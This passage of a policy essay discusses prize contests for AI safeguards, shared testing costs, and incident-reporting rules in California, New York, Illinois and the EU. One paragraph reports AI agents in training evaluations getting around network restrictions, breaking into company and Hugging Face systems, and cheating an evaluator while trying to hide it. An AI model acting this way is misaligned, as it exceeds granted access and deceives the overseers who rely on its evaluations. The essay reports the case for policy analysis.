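Paying for findings directly addresses free-riding, but the effect of a prize depends on what contestants know about each other. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies contests to find something that may not exist, such as a working safeguard. The sponsor, who needs only one success, decides how to divide the prize and whether to reveal results before the contest ends.

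Here is their two-round example with invented figures. Two labs think there is an even chance that a new safeguard is feasible. If it is, each attempt succeeds 60% of the time. An attempt costs $0.9 million and the prize is $10 million. Suppose both labs try in the first round. The table shows the expected prize money, in millions of dollars, from a second attempt by a lab that failed in the first round, assuming its rival also keeps trying until it succeeds. For public results, the table covers the case where both labs failed.

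| | Results public after each round | Results hidden until the end |
|---|---|---|
| First success takes the whole prize | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| All successful labs share the prize equally | 0.58 | 0.99 |

When results are public, two failures lower the labs' estimate of the chance that the safeguard is feasible from 50% to 14%. Another attempt is then worth less than the $0.9 million it costs, since even a lab whose rival had stopped would value it at only $0.83 million. When results are hidden, a lab knows only of its own failure and puts the chance at 29%, but in a winner-takes-all contest it must also fear that its rival has already won. Sharing the prize removes this fear because, if the rival has succeeded, the safeguard is certainly feasible and the lab can still win half.

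Only the combination of hidden results and a shared prize keeps both labs trying in both rounds. Compared with a public winner-takes-all contest, it raises the probability of finding a feasible safeguard from 84% to 97%. Hiding the results without sharing the prize leaves the probability at 84%. If the prize is shared but results are public, each lab is tempted to free-ride in the first round, because it can still win half the prize after its rival succeeds. If its rival tries at once, a lab expects to earn $1.20 million by waiting for the result and only $1.09 million by trying too. Halac and colleagues show that, in their main model, neither change on its own beats a public winner-takes-all contest. They find that a hidden contest with an equally shared prize is better if the innovation is valuable enough, and that the sponsor can sometimes do better still by announcing when a certain number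 of contestants have succeeded.

Because discoveries stay secret until the contest ends, a lab in the example may spend $0.9 million looking for a safeguard its rival has already found, which wastes about $0.2 million on average. Other labs also can't use the rival's discovery until then, so a sponsor that wanted safeguards in use quickly would need short rounds.

*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) judges contests by efficiency rather than by the chance of a discovery, and finds both winner-takes-all and equal sharing inefficient. If the losers gain too much from a discovery, they free-ride and give up too early. If they suffer from it, they keep working on hopeless projects for fear that a rival will succeed first. Efficiency therefore depends on the losers' payoff, not the winner's. A lab that can use a rival's safeguard for free gains a lot from losing, and a licence fee would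 reduce that gain.

Sharing the cost of testing helps a lab that carefully tests a model and finds a danger it can't fix, while prizes for safeguards do nothing for that lab. In the one-round example with four labs, the testing effort that was best for the industry was 0.68, which cost 0.231. If each lab pays a quarter of this, the tester's profit rises from 0.020 to 0.078 and each rival's rises from 0.032 to 0.051.

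A levy on large developers is one way to pay for joint tests. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the final text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, charges large developers a share of the cost of the office that administers the act. The levy covers only the office's expenses, but lawmakers could extend it to joint tests.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law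 in July 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to meet binding duties under the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| | Deadline for incident reports | Usage figures | Unfavourable test results | Who receives incident reports |
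|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Not required | Published summary of risk assessments at release | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not required, though the office may add reporting rules | Published summary at release | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Not required | Published summary at release, with yearly audits from 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
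| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Not among the listed contents of an incident report | Risk analysis sent to the regulator before release | EU AI Office |

All three states also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The three states define a critical safety incident narrowly and in nearly the same way. The definition covers death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The only near miss it includes is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, and only if this clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. The GPT-4o update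 would not have qualified, and neither would an incident with a highly capable model trained with less computing power, although the California Legislature encourages developers to report such cases.

None of the three state laws prescribes particular tests. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must write their own safety frameworks and publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under them, including the results. A lab therefore can't legally leave out a bad result, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements reinforces this. But the lab decides what to assess, and it has to publish only when it deploys a model. If it cancels a dangerous model, it doesn't have to publish anything about it, though it must send officials periodic summaries of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

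The Illinois audits should make concealment harder. The auditor can read unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't receive a fee that depends on the findings. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit covers only the section of the law on frameworks, assessments and published summaries. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor would check whether a developer follows its own plan for handling incidents but need not check whether it reported them to the state.

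The EU Code comes closest to requiring a test with disclosure. Developers commit to a full assessment of systemic risks, those posed by the most advanced models, before they put such a model on the market. They must first send the AI Office a report on the assessment, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. After the initial report of a serious incident, developers provide updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They have to describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. Another developer could use this detail to check for the same fault, if it were allowed to read the report.

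Rival developers can't normally read incident reports in either the EU or the United States. State officials may pass the reports to other parts of government, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public will get yearly summaries of anonymised, combined information, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline therefore helps a rival with the same fault little more than California's 15-day deadline does, unless officials choose to send out a warning. The EU Code mentions that developers may agree to share information about risks but doesn't require them to.

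California and New York don't offer to waive penalties for labs that report incidents promptly. The EU Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this statement doesn't guarantee that a regulator will ignore what it learns from the report. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares the statement with European data breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but it doubts that the principle will hold in practice.

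New York could fill some of these gaps without a new law. The State Senate authorised the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as for information after critical incidents. The office could use this power to ask for usage figures or publish warnings that other developers could act on.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers have disclosed faults fastest when the public could already see them. OpenAI published its first statement on the sycophantic GPT-4o update within a week of releasing it, while users were posting examples. The public may not learn for months about an incident that only the company can see.

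The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search is the clearest example. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. The disclosure was useful because it led Anthropic, a rival, to find incidents of its own that it had missed. Anthropic's discovery also shows that a company can have evidence of an incident without knowing it.

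Under the state laws, a delay like OpenAI's might not break any deadline. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer that doesn't investigate strange traffic may not reach that point for months. Short deadlines could even discourage investigation, just as a duty to publish results can discourage testing. The European Commission addresses part of this problem in its Code, under which developers are expected to keep track of relevant information before any serious incident, because logs may be lost or overwritten by the time somebody needs them.

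The two companies' cases may also fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. If nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion, a break-in by an agent counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator, but lawyers could dispute whether that meets this test.

OpenAI and Anthropic also published unfavourable test results in 2025, when they evaluated each other's models and found faults in both companies' products. Anthropic, for example, found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed that year to share information confidentially about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't judge how well this works without knowing how many reports the members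 exchange or how quickly.

### Objections

Labs may object that usage figures are trade secrets, since they show which products sell and to whom. But companies publish these figures when they are flattering, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. A regulator could also accept ranges. In the first example of incident-free use, a reported range of 100,000 to 200,000 uses without incident would place q between 0.033 and 0.084, which is precise enough to be useful. The state laws already let developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they keep the original for five years and, as far as secrecy allows, describe and justify what they removed. Labs could also use redactions to hide bad results, so somebody independent needs to read the unredacted version, as the auditors in Illinois will.

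Antitrust is a greater concern for a pool run by labs than for one run by a regulator. Labs that report to an agency because the law requires it have made no agreement with each other, and the agency can choose which findings to pass on, leaving out release dates, prices and product plans that rivals could use to coordinate. A private pool could adopt the same limits, but its members would still have to show that they weren't using it to restrict output or exclude smaller competitors.

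Published findings can also help criminals, particularly if they explain how to get around a safeguard. A 90-day confidentiality period addresses this for hosted models, because the developer can fix the model for everybody before publication. It works less well for models with public weights, because some people will never install the fix, so a description of the attack remains dangerous after the period ends. The developer can still publish the kind of harm, the number of uses and the versions affected, and share the working method only with people who need it for defence.

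Finally, overlapping rules could take staff away from safety work. A large developer may soon have to report one incident to three states and the EU, using different forms and meeting different deadlines. The state laws reduce this burden by allowing officials to accept reports filed under an equivalent federal rule, although developers would still have to send New York a copy. They also let developers file a short first report and amend it later. A common form would help more, especially if developers could use it to report usage figures and monitoring methods once rather than separately to each state.

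Regulators also need enough staff to read the reports. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had written the rules for 5 to 15 developers, but warned that the law's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. In the earlier example of three rivals with the same fault, 83 harms would occur instead of 9 if the office received a report after three days but took another month to act on it.
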